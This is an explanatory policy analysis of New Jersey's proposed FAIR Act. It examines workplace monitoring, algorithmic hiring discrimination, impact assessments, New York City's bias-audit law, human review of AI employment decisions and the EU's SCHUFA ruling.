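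It is also unclear how far ahead an employer must disclose a quota. If the bill's 60-day notice period applies to every new target as well as new systems, a warehouse that wants to raise its quota on 1 December would have to announce it by 2 October. If it doesn't, notice on the morning of the shift might be enough, and software that recalculates the target daily could comply by displaying the number on the scanner.

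### Idle time as grounds for punishment

The bill would bar employers from taking adverse action based "solely" on data from continuous time-tracking tools, such as keystroke loggers and idle-time trackers. For example, it would protect an insurance clerk whose computer was idle for three hours while the clerk read a paper file. This rule appears in Brodner's article but not in Gelman's.

If the bill prohibits only dismissals based "solely" on time-tracking data, employers could easily get around it. A manager who wanted to dismiss a clerk for three hours of idle time could add two late files to the dismissal letter, and the idle time would no longer be the only reason. Adding a second tracker's data would probably not help, because both reasons would still come from time tracking. The outcome is less clear if the manager asks the clerk about the three hours and the clerk can't remember.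 The manager could call the missing explanation a separate reason, although nobody would have asked for one without the tracker.

The bill's ban on decisions based "exclusively or determinatively" on AI outputs is broader. It might cover a dismissal in which the late files were only a pretext. But a simple keystroke log may not count as an AI output, which would leave the clerk with only the weaker protection.

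It is also unclear whether a warehouse scanner counts as a continuous time-tracking tool. A scanner mainly counts items, but the gaps between scans are used to calculate time off task. If it does count as one, the warehouse could not discipline a picker for idle minutes alone. Otherwise, only the quota rules and the bill's general protections would apply.

### How employers could still measure work

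Employers can object that they have to measure output, and that a company that can't tell who is working will end up treating its best and worst workers alike. For the warehouse, the bill mostly meets this objection. The employer could still count scans, set a safe quota of 100 items an hour, tell everyone about it and discipline a picker who kept missing it, as long as it followed the bill's other rules, including human review. FAIR Act NJ tells workers that they shouldn't lose their jobs "because AI says you didn't work fast enough." The bill would not quite guarantee that, because a picker could still lose a job for working too slowly, as measured by software.

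Most office employers could also adapt. An insurer could count the claims a clerk settles and check a sample for mistakes, which would reveal more about the clerk's work than keystrokes do. It could still track idle time and use the results as a reason to talk to the clerk, since the rule Brodner describes limits punishment, not tracking.

The objection is stronger for jobs that consist partly of waiting. A night-shift agent on an emergency repair line may get four calls in eight hours, and the employer is paying the agent to be available for them. If the agent falls asleep from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. and nobody calls, the computer's idle log may be the only evidence. The employer could instead place test calls or ask the agent to confirm every hour that they are awake, but some agents would find the hourly check more intrusive than the log.

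## Discrimination, independent assessments and notice

A warehouse that gives every applicant the same test can still turn away far more women than men. Employers can easily do this by accident with hiring software, which many in New Jersey use. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General and Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), 63% of participating employers in a 2024 Rutgers survey used at least one AI-enabled tool to recruit applicants or make hiring decisions, and 47% agreed that such tools might lead to unfair outcomes. These figures are more directly relevant to the FAIR Act than the campaign's figures, but they are two years old and don't show how many applicants the software turned away.

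### How software can discriminate without data on race or sex

A vendor might build an applicant-scoring program from the résumés of a company's current employees, so that it gives high scores to applicants who resemble them. If most of those employees are white men, the program may lower a woman's score for listing "women's field hockey" instead of football, or a Black applicant's score for belonging to a Black student group. These examples come from the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025). Deleting race and sex from the data doesn't solve the problem, because hobbies, schools, addresses and first names carry much of the same information.

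A program can also predict the wrong thing. The state's guidance describes a 2019 study, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, of software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the software predicted who would cost the most. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients who were equally ill. The software therefore underestimated their needs, although its data did not explicitly include race. Similarly, a hiring program that predicts supervisors' ratings would underrate older workers if supervisors had done so in the past.

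Software that judges personality from facial expressions in video interviews may give low scores to people with darker skin or with disabilities if its developers tested it mostly on white people without disabilities. Even a basic online form will exclude applicants whose religion forbids work on Saturday if it rejects everyone who can't work Monday through Saturday.

Software is not always worse than a recruiter, who may have the same prejudices and leave no record of them. The state's guidance acknowledges that well-designed tools can reduce discrimination. But a flawed program can affect far more applicants than one recruiter, because it can screen them for hundreds of employers.

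### What a selection rate shows

If 100 men and 100 women apply to the warehouse, and 60 men and 36 women score high enough for an interview, the selection rates are 60% and 36%. Auditors divide the lower rate by the higher to get the impact ratio, which is 0.6 here. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. For the ratio to reach 0.8, the warehouse would have to pass 48 women, 12 more than in this example.

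With 100 people in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be luck. If the program treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur roughly once in 1,000 times. A similar ratio in smaller groups is much weaker evidence of unequal treatment. If six of ten men and four of ten women passed, the ratio would be 0.67, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the 64 women who failed would have been good at the job, or why the gap exists. The program might penalize women's hobbies, or the job might require a forklift license that fewer of the women had. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that a program is fair. If 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.92, yet the program rejects women five times as often as men.

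The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Employers can use it to identify practices to examine, but a court still has to decide whether a practice is lawful.

### What New Jersey law already forbids

FAIR Act NJ tells workers that it is illegal for humans to discriminate on the job and that "the same should go for AI." New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination, which covers race, sex, age, disability, religion and many other characteristics, already applies to algorithms just as it applies to people, according to the state's January 2025 guidance. An employer is liable for discrimination by a program it bought, even if it had no part in developing the program. The guidance set out how the state understood existing law and created no new obligations.

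More detailed rules on disparate impact from the Division on Civil Rights, the agency that enforces this law, took effect on 15 December 2025. Disparate impact is discrimination, intended or not, through a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The state's announcement, Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025), describes the rules as clarifying the law without creating additional liability. The rules matter more than they might have a few years ago because the federal government is reconsidering its own disparate-impact protections, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) notes.

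A woman the warehouse's program rejected could use the 0.6 ratio as evidence of a disparate impact. The warehouse would then have to show that the score was job related and consistent with business necessity. Under the rules, a job-related practice has a "demonstrable relationship" to success in the job and measures the person's fitness for that specific job. If the warehouse showed this, she could still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to achieve the same purpose, such as a short trial shift. The alternative doesn't have to work equally well. An employer can't reject it just because it takes somewhat more money or time, according to *New Jersey Takes The Lead On AI Accountability In The Workplace* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cole Schotz.

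Buying the program from a reputable vendor would not be enough to protect the warehouse. An employer must take reasonable steps to check that a vendor's product complies with the law, but according to Cole Schotz, the division does not regard those steps as a complete defense.

Existing law forbids most of the discrimination the campaign describes, but it is hard to use against software that nobody outside the company can examine. The rules require empirical proof, such as selection rates for men and women, and an applicant who merely knows several other women who failed can't meet that standard. The warehouse and its vendor have the data, while most rejected applicants never learn that a program scored them, let alone how it scored everyone else.

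### What the bill would add

Under section 2(j) of the Senate bill, as Gelman describes it, employers could not use monitoring tools or automated decision systems to guess a person's protected characteristics or union membership, or to make judgments based on them. The ban also covers any trait "not directly related to job performance".

The ban on inference would apply to a program that guesses applicants' ethnicity from their names, even if the guess does not change anyone's score. The state's disparate-impact rules do not list union membership as a protected characteristic, so the bill would fill a gap in state discrimination law if an employer used software to predict who was likely to join a union.

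The ban on unrelated traits is the broadest of these and would probably have the most effect. If a program penalizes "women's field hockey", the vendor could deny that it uses a protected characteristic, because it arguably relies on a hobby rather than the applicant's sex. But field hockey has no direct connection with picking orders in a warehouse, so an applicant for that job could challenge its use without proving that the program passed fewer women. She would need to know what information the program used, which may be easier to find out than the results for every applicant.

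The older law would still matter where a trait is clearly relevant to the job. A requirement to lift 20 pounds may be directly related to warehouse work and still exclude more women than men. Section 2(j) would allow software to screen for it. But under the disparate-impact rules, the warehouse would have to show that the requirement is necessary, and an applicant could propose an alternative.

Read literally, the ban could also hinder fair treatment. Cole Schotz warns that productivity software may penalize a worker who takes extra breaks because of a disability or to express breast milk. An employer could record the worker's right to those breaks so that the software ignores them, but the software would then rely on a protected characteristic. A court is unlikely to forbid this, since the Law Against Discrimination can require the breaks. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding exceptions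 for accommodations and for auditors who have to estimate applicants' race or sex to check a program for bias.

### A score based on commuting distance

The phrase "not directly related to job performance" is harder to apply to information that predicts something an employer reasonably cares about. For example, the warehouse's program might subtract ten points from applicants who live more than 15 miles away, because its records show that pickers with long commutes are late more often.

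Under existing law, an applicant could challenge the penalty only by showing that it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Black applicants might be able to show this if the towns near the warehouse were mostly white and Black applicants tended to live farther away. The warehouse would then have to show that distance measured fitness for the job. An applicant who belonged to no disadvantaged group would have no claim, even if the penalty was unreasonable.

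Under the FAIR Act, anyone who lost points could object. The warehouse might reply that an address is not a "trait", since the word usually means a personal quality. That reading would badly weaken the ban, because addresses, schools and gaps in employment can serve as proxies for race or sex.

The warehouse's better argument is that punctuality is part of a picker's performance, but the program measures distance instead. If 8% of pickers who live far away were often late, compared with 5% of those who live nearby, distance would help predict lateness, but 92% of the people who lost points would have been punctual. The word "directly" seems intended to rule out this kind of guess, so the penalty is probably unlawful. The warehouse could instead ask all applicants whether they could reliably arrive by 6 a.m., or check how punctual they were in previous jobs.

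The answer may be different for a technician who has to reach a hospital within 30 minutes when its generator fails, because living close enough is practically part of the job. Even so, travel time would be a better measure than miles, since ten miles on a highway can take less time than four across a city.

This test would be hard to pass for programs that find patterns in hundreds of pieces of information without anyone choosing them. A vendor would have to identify each piece, defend its connection to the job, and drop some accurate predictors. Employers may object that this makes hiring worse. Section 2(j) also leaves an odd gap because it covers only software. A recruiter who rejected every application from a distant town by hand would be subject only to existing discrimination law.

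### From assessment to notice

Section 3 would require employers to get an independent impact assessment before deploying an automated employment decision system or monitoring tool. Gelman's summary doesn't specify how independent the assessor must be or who pays. If the warehouse pays, as seems likely, an assessor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. A ban on financial ties to the vendor would help, but it wouldn't remove that incentive.

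The assessor would then have to study the program before the warehouse had used it on anyone. The assessor could look at results from other employers, although their applicants and passing scores may be quite different. The assessor could also run the program on the warehouse's applications from last year without using the scores to make decisions. This would show how many men and women would have passed, and it should be lawful as long as the trial doesn't count as deployment. Monitoring tools are harder to test this way because a scanner can't record work that has already been done.

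The report would go into a public registry at the Department of Labor, which could partly solve the rejected applicant's problem of getting evidence. If the report gave selection rates by sex, she could look up the ratio of 0.6 instead of suing to get it. However, Gelman's summary doesn't specify what the reports must contain, and a registry of vague assurances would be of little use. Employers and vendors will probably try to keep technical details out of the registry to protect trade secrets.

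Finally, section 6 would require the warehouse to give workers and their union 60 days' written notice. If the notice had to describe the finished assessment, the assessor would have to finish at least 60 days before the program went into use. The union could use that time to question the quota or ask for changes, but nothing in Gelman's summary gives it a veto. An employer whose program suddenly failed might have to wait two months to use a replacement.

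The notice rule fits current employees better than job applicants. The warehouse can't write to people 60 days before they decide to apply. It could put a notice in the job advertisement, but it's unclear whether that would be enough. The bill also needs a rule for updates, since vendors may change their software every few weeks. Requiring a new assessment for each small correction would be unreasonable, but an employer shouldn't be able to rely on an assessment of a program that the vendor has since rebuilt.

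### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to obtain an independent audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and race. The law doesn't require any particular result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, subject to other discrimination laws.

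Early compliance looked very low. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%), but couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers software only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test, so two companies could use the same program and only one might have to audit it. An employer may also have no audit because it doesn't use such software.

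The published audits also had serious problems. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them through early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central collection. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Some audits did not use real applicants, and in at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with random numbers.

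The largest problem was missing information about applicants' race and sex, which affected 83% of the audits. In the warehouse example, if another 50 applicants didn't give their sex, the women's true selection rate could be much lower or higher than 36%. The men's rate is 60% in every row of this table.

| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Women who passed | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
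|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 36 of 100 | 36% | 0.60 |
| All women, and none passed | 36 of 150 | 24% | 0.40 |
| All women, and all passed | 86 of 150 | 57% | 0.96 |

The researchers applied the same method to the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

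An audit may also measure the wrong stage of hiring. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's law doesn't specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole decision process. For programs that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women do, a nearly equal ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 18 top scorers, 12 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.5.

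Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the agency handled complaints and reviewed employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. One company may account for several of the 17 instances. The city has since promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

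New York's experience doesn't show whether audits can reduce discrimination, because few employers published one and nobody knows how many should have.

### Which of these problems New Jersey would avoid

The public registry is the clearest improvement. Applicants, unions and researchers could find reports in one place, and the state could keep old reports when employers filed new ones. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection like this, along with a standard format that computers can read. New Jersey would need the format too, or researchers would again spend months copying numbers out of documents.

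The FAIR Act would probably also cover more software than New York City's law, because it would require assessments of monitoring tools as well as decision systems. The city's law is limited to programs whose output dominates the decision, and section 9 of the FAIR Act would forbid employers from using roughly those same programs. If New Jersey copied the city's definition, employers would have to file assessments mainly for systems they couldn't lawfully use. Brodner refers to "covered" systems, however, so which software needs an assessment still depends on the exact definition.

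Enforcement of New York's law depends on complaints to the city, and job seekers can't sue under it. New Jersey workers could sue, and they would learn from the 60-day notice that a system existed. Those rights would make it riskier for employers to ignore the law, particularly where a union was paying attention. They would help rejected applicants less, because an applicant may never learn that the employer used software. The registry wouldn't show whether a company that filed nothing was required to file, so the state would have to inspect employers or ask vendors for lists of their customers to find out.

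New Jersey could repeat other mistakes. A registry doesn't supply missing data on race or sex, and Gelman's summary mentions no required method for handling it. It also doesn't mention repeat assessments, which New York requires every year. A program that was fair when the warehouse bought it might become unfair as the vendor changed it or different people applied. The summary doesn't cover what happens if the assessor finds a ratio of 0.6. The employer might be able to file the report, give notice and use the program anyway, leaving workers to challenge it under section 2(j) or the existing discrimination law.

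### Earlier bills on bias audits

New Jersey legislators have been trying for several years to require bias audits. An earlier bill passed the Assembly Labor Committee, but the Senate version made no progress, according to StateScoop's *New Jersey lawmakers mull restrictions on AI in hiring software*, and the bill did not become law. Another, A3854, followed in February 2024. BillTrack50's *NJ A3854* (2024) shows that an Assembly committee approved a substitute text that May and sent it to the Labor Committee. The bill lapsed on 12 January 2026, the same day as Senator Zwicker's bill on auditing standards.

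Assembly members introduced new versions of both the next day. A1021 has the same title as Zwicker's bill, and LegiList's *A 1021* (2026) lists no action after its introduction. A2726 has the same title as A3854 and is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, as is the Assembly version of the FAIR Act.

A2726 is narrower than the FAIR Act because it covers only decision tools, not monitoring, but its audit rules are stricter. According to BillTrack50's summary, *NJ A2726* (2026), a tool would need a new audit every year, and its developer would have to carry out the latest audit's recommendations before anyone could sell or use it in the state. Employers would have to notify candidates at least ten days before using the tool and tell them within 30 days after using it which qualifications or characteristics it had assessed. Adding these rules to the FAIR Act would strengthen its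 assessments and give job applicants a notice period that employers could meet.

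## Human responsibility for hiring and firing

The FAIR Act's central rule, in section 9, bans employers from basing employment decisions "exclusively or determinatively" on AI outputs. The rule applies each time an employer makes a decision about someone, whereas an impact assessment is done before a system is used. According to Gelman, the section also calls for trained reviewers who can overrule the system. Brodner describes the requirement as "meaningful human oversight".

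"Exclusively" is easy to apply. If a program emails rejections and nobody reviews them, the rejections are based exclusively on its output. "Determinatively" is harder to apply, because a person can take part in a decision without affecting the result. Suppose the warehouse fills a supervisor's job using a formula that gives 40% of the weight to a program's score and 60% to a manager's rating.

| Candidate | Program's score | Manager's rating | Combined score |
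|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 78 |
| Ben | 50 | 80 | 68 |

The manager prefers Ben, but Ana gets the job. Although the manager's rating officially counts for 60% of the total, the program's scores determine the outcome because they are 40 points apart and the manager's are only 10 apart. The employer could still cite the 60% as proof of human control.

A court could ask whether a different output would have changed the result. Under that test, the formula would be unlawful, but so would the decision of a manager who interviewed two equally good candidates, thought about them for a week and used the score to break the tie. The court could instead ask whether a person exercised real judgment. The tie-break would then be lawful, which fits better with a bill that lets employers keep using scores. But it is harder to prove that someone exercised judgment than to prove what a calculation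 produced, and neither Gelman nor Brodner mentions a definition that would settle the matter.

### Software that decides, recommends or filters

Some software makes the firing decision itself, such as an app that closes a driver's account when the driver's rating falls too low. Amazon and Uber workers have long documented "robo-firing", according to Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*. Other software only recommends a decision. It might list a picker for dismissal, but the picker isn't fired until a manager approves.

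An applicant-ranking program can also control which applications a recruiter sees. Guidance from the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights lists "whether a human reviewer reads an applicant's resume" among the things automated tools help determine.

Section 9 clearly forbids an app from firing a driver by itself. It allows a manager to act on a recommendation, as long as the manager actually makes the decision. Software that filters applicants is the hardest case, because the recruiter chooses, but only among the applicants the software shows. Several state bills define automated decision systems to include software that assists human decisions as well as software that replaces them. As Tech Policy Press explains, this stops employers from escaping a law by claiming that it doesn't cover their software. Even with a broad definition, whether a particular decision is lawful in New Jersey would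 still depend on how much the software's output determined it.

### The 950 applications nobody reads

If 1,000 people apply for jobs at the warehouse and the recruiter reads only the 50 applications a program ranks highest, the other 950 people are rejected without anyone reading their applications.

Section 9 probably forbids the 950 rejections because they rest exclusively on an AI output, in the ordinary meaning of those words. The recruiter decided to stop after 50 applications, but the software's ranking determined which 50 those were, and the applicant in 400th place failed only because of that ranking. The recruiter could say that a person made every decision that mattered, by choosing whom to interview and where to stop reading, but this fairly describes only what happened to the first 50.

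That interpretation would be expensive for employers, because reading all 1,000 applications at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours, while reading the top 50 would take less than two. Oddly, a recruiter who read the first 50 applications to arrive and ignored the rest would not break the rule, although arrival order is less informative about an applicant than a decent ranking. Employers would therefore argue that an applicant whom nobody has considered has not yet received a decision. If a court agreed, section 9 would do very little to limit hiring software, because almost any program could reject people by placing them low on a list.

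The recruiter could also read a random 50 of the 950. If five of them deserved an interview, the program had probably passed over around 95 suitable people, though a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error. The check would take under two hours and show whether the ranking worked. A person still wouldn't decide each rejection, so the check would satisfy the bill only if legislators added it as an alternative.

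Four in five organizations that use AI in hiring said in a survey that someone always reviews an application before they reject it, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The figure is hard to interpret because a recruiter might count scrolling past 950 names as review.

### 200 dismissals in an hour

In another case, the software recommends 200 dismissals and a manager approves them all in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. The manager has the authority to refuse and signs every dismissal. Unlike the applicants whose applications no one read, each worker has, on paper, had a decision from a human.

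In 18 seconds a manager can read a name, a score and a one-line reason, but can't open a maintenance log or call a supervisor. Section 9 probably forbids a decision made this way, because the manager has no information other than the output to base it on. Spending 15 minutes on each of 200 workers would take 50 hours, more than a working week.

Speed alone doesn't show whether a review was adequate. If the program only listed 200 seasonal workers whose contracts end on 31 December, the manager would have almost nothing to judge, and 18 seconds might be enough. A manager could also meet a legal minimum of, say, ten minutes per case by leaving a window open on the screen. The California Legislature's *SB 947* would instead require a reviewer to corroborate the program's output with other evidence, such as personnel files, the worker's own work or witness interviews. The 18-second manager would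 fail that test for not checking other evidence, regardless of the time spent. In describing section 9, Gelman mentions training and authority but no duty to look for other evidence.

### A supervisor who asks a chatbot

A warehouse supervisor tells a chatbot that a picker has been late three times this month and asks whether to give a written warning. The chatbot recommends one and drafts the letter, and the supervisor prints and signs it.

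The chatbot produced a recommendation that the supervisor used to judge someone, so it arguably acted as an automated decision system, although the company didn't buy it for that purpose. Whether its advice was determinative depends on what the supervisor would have done anyway. If the supervisor had already decided on a warning and only wanted help with the wording, the advice was not determinative. If the supervisor was undecided and simply followed the advice, the warning is probably unlawful, even though the letter could be the same in both cases.

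The advice is also based entirely on the supervisor's account. If the picker was late because the company had changed the shift times without telling everyone, the advice can't reflect that unless the supervisor mentions it. A more careful supervisor might ask the chatbot what the company's lateness policy says, check the answer against the policy itself and talk to the picker before deciding.

This case is the hardest of the three to police. A ranking program leaves records on the company's or vendor's servers, while a conversation with a chatbot may exist only on the supervisor's phone. The picker would have no reason to ask about it, and the employer may not know about it either. The employer would also have trouble giving 60 days' notice of a system that a supervisor started using without planning to. Employers would probably respond by forbidding supervisors to ask chatbots about discipline,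 or by providing an approved one that keeps a log. Legislators could clarify the rule by stating whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a covered system.

### Seeing the data and appealing

Section 8 would give workers a right to see the data behind an adverse decision and appeal to a human reviewer. For example, a picker who gets a warning for averaging 95 items an hour against a quota of 100 might be able to see the data behind the warning and ask a person to review it.

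1. The picker learns that software contributed to the warning. The advance notice about the scanners would help, but the warning itself would be a better place to say so.
2. The picker asks for the data. The records show 950 scans in ten hours, with one gap of 30 minutes.
3. The picker compares the gap with what happened that day, and remembers waiting for someone to fix a conveyor belt.
4. The picker appeals and tells the reviewer about the belt.
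5. The reviewer checks the maintenance log, removes the half hour, gets a rate of 100 and withdraws the warning.

The appeal works here because the picker supplied a fact that the program didn't have. A manager who only looks at the program's output before signing wouldn't have that fact either. Appeals may therefore correct mistakes that the first review misses, even if the second reviewer is no more careful.

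The data would be less useful to someone who failed a more complicated test. A rejected applicant might learn that the program recorded two previous jobs and a 14-month gap, and gave a score of 62. The applicant could then spot a factual mistake, such as a missing job, but could not tell how many points the gap took off. To challenge the score itself, the applicant would need an explanation of how the program weighs its inputs. Gelman writes of a right to see "the data", which may not include that explanation. Gelman also refers to workers, so it is unclear whether the right would cover applicants.

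Gelman's summary gives no deadline for the employer to hand over the data or decide the appeal. Delay would be harder on a dismissed picker, who still has rent to pay, than on one with a written warning. The summary also doesn't specify whether a dismissal would be on hold during the appeal, or whether the manager who signed it, and so has an obvious reason to confirm it, could be the reviewer.

Appeals also help only the workers who file them. If ten of the 200 dismissals were mistakes and four of those ten workers appealed, even a perfect reviewer would leave six mistakes uncorrected. Workers who have no union or have already found a new job may well not appeal.

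### The argument behind the slogan

The argument behind the slogan "No one should be fired by a robot" is that dismissal does serious harm, automated systems make mistakes, and a human reviewer will catch enough of those mistakes to justify the time it takes. An employer should therefore have a person decide.

Dismissal does serious harm because the worker loses a wage and, in the United States, often health insurance. A single rejected application usually does much less harm, so the argument for human responsibility is weaker for hiring, although a program that rejects applicants can affect far more people.

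There is good evidence that AI systems make mistakes, at least in hiring. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reported significant gender and racial discrimination by some systems in a simulation, especially against Black men. According to the University of Washington, the three language models tested favored white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. They never favored a name associated with Black men over one associated with white men. Those models are more than two years old, and current ones may do better or worse. The research covers résumé screening, so it gives no error rate for software that recommends dismissals.

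The argument depends most on the claim that a human reviewer will catch the mistakes, and the evidence for that is the weakest.

The campaign's second argument doesn't depend on that claim. FAIR Act NJ says humans should be "responsible for hiring and firing decisions." A named manager can explain a dismissal to the worker, answer questions about it in court, and refuse to do something that seems wrong. A worker may reasonably want this even if the manager makes as many mistakes as the program. But this responsibility does little for the worker if the manager can only report that the score was low. It may also be unfair to blame the manager for a system that someone else chose and that the manager had 18 seconds to check.

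### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

In the most relevant experiment, University of Washington researchers had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 jobs, including nurse practitioner, computer systems analyst and housekeeper (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*). For each job, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

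Each participant did this four times, once with no AI recommendation and three times with recommendations that the researchers wrote to imitate an AI system. One set was neutral and recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Another was severely biased and recommended only candidates from one group. The third was moderately biased, at rates the researchers took from tests of real language models. For example, for high-status jobs with white and Black candidates, it favored white men about 84% of the time.

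Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no recommendation or a neutral one. When the recommendations were biased, they favored the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias fitted common stereotypes or contradicted them, which suggests that participants were following the system rather than their own prejudices. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could still be influenced by them in some circumstances.

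This is strong evidence against the idea that adding a person removes bias, but the 90% figure is easy to misread. It is the share of choices in which a participant picked more people from the favored group. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose three of the other four, so one group always had a majority. The severe bias therefore raised the chance that the favored group had the majority from roughly even to about nine in ten.

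Following the system also didn't lower the quality of the candidates the participants chose, because the four men were equally qualified. A manager who dismisses a good worker by mistake could notice the effects. The participants were online volunteers who didn't answer to a company, and nobody would complain to them afterward. These differences could make real managers more careful. But a manager who has to get through 200 cases is also busier than someone with four minutes for five résumés.

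The participants also had little chance to recognize the bias, because each of them saw a severely biased list only once. An unbiased program that picked two of the four qualified men at random would choose both white men one time in six, so a single list doesn't prove bias. A recruiter who reviews applications one at a time has the same problem. The bias shows up in the selection rates across hundreds of applicants, so reviewers can't replace the impact assessment.

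*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were skeptical of AI tended to accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent. New York City's hiring law nevertheless exempts some software if humans are still involved. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* reports that Kyra Wilson, the lead researcher on the Washington study, warned that this could make hiring more biased, because people sometimes trust a decision from technology more than one from a person.

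### How people do without AI

A reviewer who ignores the software may also be unfair. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than otherwise similar ones with Black-sounding names.

The Washington participants showed no such preference when they chose alone. They may have been less prejudiced, or they may have behaved better because they knew they were in a study and saw candidates of different races side by side. The 2004 employers didn't know they were being studied, so their behavior is probably the better guide to what recruiters ordinarily do.

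*Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a 2022 field study by Pisanelli in which automated résumé screening reduced the gap between men's and women's interview invitation rates by almost two-thirds, compared with human recruiters. For example, if recruiters invited 30% of the men and 21% of the women, a reduction of that size would shrink the gap from nine percentage points to a little over three. A recruiter who often overruled the program might bring the old gap back.

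Section 9 would require a human decision for both hiring and firing. This seems right for dismissals, since the worker usually has information that the program can't have. The case is weaker for the first sorting of 1,000 applications, where a tested program may be fairer than a tired recruiter and where following the rule would take employers the most time.

### What would make review work better

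In the Washington experiment, some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, before they screened the résumés. This made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The effect is useful but much smaller than that of the biased recommendations.

Wilson and colleagues also review earlier experiments on over-reliance, where people accept a system's wrong advice. Explaining the advice can reduce over-reliance, depending on the kind of explanation, and seems to help more with difficult tasks. Over-reliance is less common when a task is easy, which suggests that review will work better for some employment decisions than others. It is easy to check whether a conveyor belt stopped at 10:02 if the maintenance log is open on the same screen, but choosing the best of four similar applicants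 is hard, and an unsure recruiter may welcome a recommendation.

The timing of the software's recommendation probably matters too. The participants chose evenly before they saw any biased advice, so an employer could have reviewers read the evidence and write down their own view before seeing the recommendation. The experiment didn't test this approach, which would take longer and would be useless where the evidence consists of the program's own measurements.

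The bill's reference to "trained" reviewers could cover any of these methods, or just an hour-long video on how to use the dashboard. A manager may also have formal authority to override the system but be discouraged from using it. If managers had to write a page of justification for each override and nothing for each approval, most would soon learn to approve the system's decisions.

An employer could show a regulator how often its reviewers overrule the software, but this number is easy to misread. Suppose again that ten of 200 recommended dismissals are mistakes. A manager who overruled 20 recommendations at random would, on average, keep one of those ten workers and 19 whom the company had good reason to dismiss. A better test would add a few invented cases with obvious errors and count how many the manager catches. Employers already test staff in much the same way with fake phishing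 emails.

### The European rule and the SCHUFA judgment

The European Union has had a similar rule since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissals and job rejections would normally qualify. If "solely" is read narrowly, an employer could avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the software's decisions.

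The EU's Court of Justice made that escape harder on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low credit score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained the general method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only produced scores, and that the bank made the decision.

The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a formula that only SCHUFA knew.

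Under this reasoning, the warehouse vendor's score of 62 would count as the decision if applicants below 70 almost never got an interview. The 950 applicants whose applications no one read would be covered for the same reason. The European test looks at what usually follows from a score, which is easier to prove than what a manager was thinking. But close agreement between managers and the software doesn't always show that managers are deferring to it, since a careful manager would also agree with an accurate program most of the time.

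| | FAIR Act | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | Decisions based "exclusively or determinatively" on AI outputs | Decisions based "solely" on automated processing, including scores on which others draw strongly |
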